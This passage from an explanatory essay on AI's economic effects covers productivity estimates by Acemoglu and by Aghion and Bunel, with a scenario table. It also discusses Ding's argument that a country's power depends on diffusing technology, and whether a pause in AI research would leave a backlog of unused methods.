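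Faster progress in the laboratory doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster either. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of a firm's costs. An AI system that cuts the cost of the task by 90% saves the firm 4.5% of its total costs. A better system that cuts it by 99% does the task at a tenth of the first system's cost, but saves the firm only 4.95%. Larger gains have to come from new tasks or products, and the firm has to reorganise before it gets most of those gains.

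In a simple estimate from Narayanan's slides, labour productivity rises by 0.125–0.875% if people use generative AI for 0.5–3.5% of working hours and it saves a quarter of the time in those hours. At the more recent figure of 5.7% of hours, the same method gives about 1.4%. The actual effect is probably smaller, since executives report much smaller gains and workers may not use the time they save to produce more.

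Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known ten-year estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a result in growth accounting, known as Hulten's theorem, under which a modest cost saving raises total factor productivity by

share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI. He assumed that 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, the proportion Svanberg and colleagues had calculated for visual tasks. That gives 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments, on writing and customer support, suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowered the ten-year figure to under 0.53% to allow for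 tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

The 23% represents adoption in the calculation, so raising it shows what faster adoption would do. The first row of the table is Acemoglu's estimate, and the others change one input at a time.

| Tasks exposed to AI | Of these, share automated in ten years | Cost saving per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
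| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 100% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 100% | 28.8% | 11.5% |

Complete adoption roughly quadruples the gain but leaves it below 3%. The last two rows require better AI, which can do more tasks or save more on each one. Acemoglu took his inputs from tools of 2022–23 and a study of computer vision, so we can infer little from his low estimate about the effects of a decade of further innovation. He also leaves out gains from entirely new products and from faster scientific research, which could be the largest of all.

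Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), used the same formula but interpreted the evidence on its inputs more favourably. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, in a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Anthropic's estimate of 1–1.2% a year, which allows for checking and rework, is near the top of that range. Goldman Sachs is also optimistic, and values the income that AI's productivity gains will bring to US owners of capital at $8 trillion in today's money, with plausible estimates from $5 trillion to $19 trillion.

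Even the highest of these annual estimates would be compatible with either a constant or an accelerating pace of AI innovation in the laboratory. AI researchers expect a long gap between capability and economic use. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 AI Impacts survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, but remained decades later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. Little change in productivity statistics in 2030 therefore wouldn't show that AI innovation had slowed.

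### Diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies the distinction between invention and diffusion to competition between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it can spread a general-purpose technology through its economy than on whether it dominates the most important new industries. In many other accounts of the rise of great powers, a country pulls ahead by dominating those industries.

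Germany led the world in much of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these methods. Ding finds a similar pattern in the later competition between Japan and the United States. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms in many other industries made more use of computers.

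A few historical cases can't settle the question, especially since the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant resources. AI might be an exception if a small group could gain a decisive military or cyber advantage from a new model before the rest of the economy had learned to use it. But Ding's argument is a good reason for governments to care about adoption even when their laboratories are ahead.

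It does not support the claim that slow adoption slows invention. Germany's chemists remained highly inventive while American industry pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor, who name Ding as an influence, likewise recommend that governments promote diffusion by investing in training, open data and energy, because they think countries will gain or lose most of the benefits of AI through diffusion.

### The backlog of unused methods

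Others draw the opposite conclusion from slow adoption, and expect the backlog of unused methods to bring years of change even if research stops. An opinion article in The National (2026), responding to Amodei's call for a slower pace, argues that companies would still have an "enormous backlog" of valuable opportunities in customer service, finance, procurement and other areas, and could use a pause to catch up.

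The evidence for a backlog is reasonably good. Firms already use AI successfully for writing and processing documents, but most use it lightly, and many manufacturers have yet to adopt image recognition, even though it works. In OpenAI's own research, which the article cites, 75% of surveyed workers said AI let them do tasks they previously couldn't, and the heaviest users reported much larger benefits than the typical employee. Factories likewise kept gaining from electric unit drive for decades after its invention.

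METR's trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI, is weak evidence for the article's claim that organisations are the main bottleneck. The programmers were working on their own tasks in projects they knew well, so company procedures don't explain the result. An explanation that fits at least as well is that the tools weren't yet good enough, and more time for reorganisation would not have fixed that.

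A pause in innovation might even speed up adoption in some firms. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on rebuilding a process around one model and saves $60,000 a year. If a new model makes the set-up obsolete after one year, the company loses $40,000. If the set-up lasts three years, it gains $80,000. Rapid innovation can therefore be a reason to wait. But many firms adopted AI because new models could do things that earlier ones couldn't, and a pause would remove that reason. The forecast that half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028 is based on years in which the models kept improving, and nobody knows how much lower it would be without those improvements.

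Existing methods would therefore probably keep changing the economy for years if research stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of current capabilities over three to five years are "anyone's guess", so even the direction of some changes is uncertain.

All of this would be diffusion. A bank that connected a 2026 model to its records in 2031 might save a lot of money and redesign hundreds of jobs, but the model would be no more capable. If the bank's engineers found a way to make the model solve harder problems, that would count as AI innovation, so research would not really have stopped.
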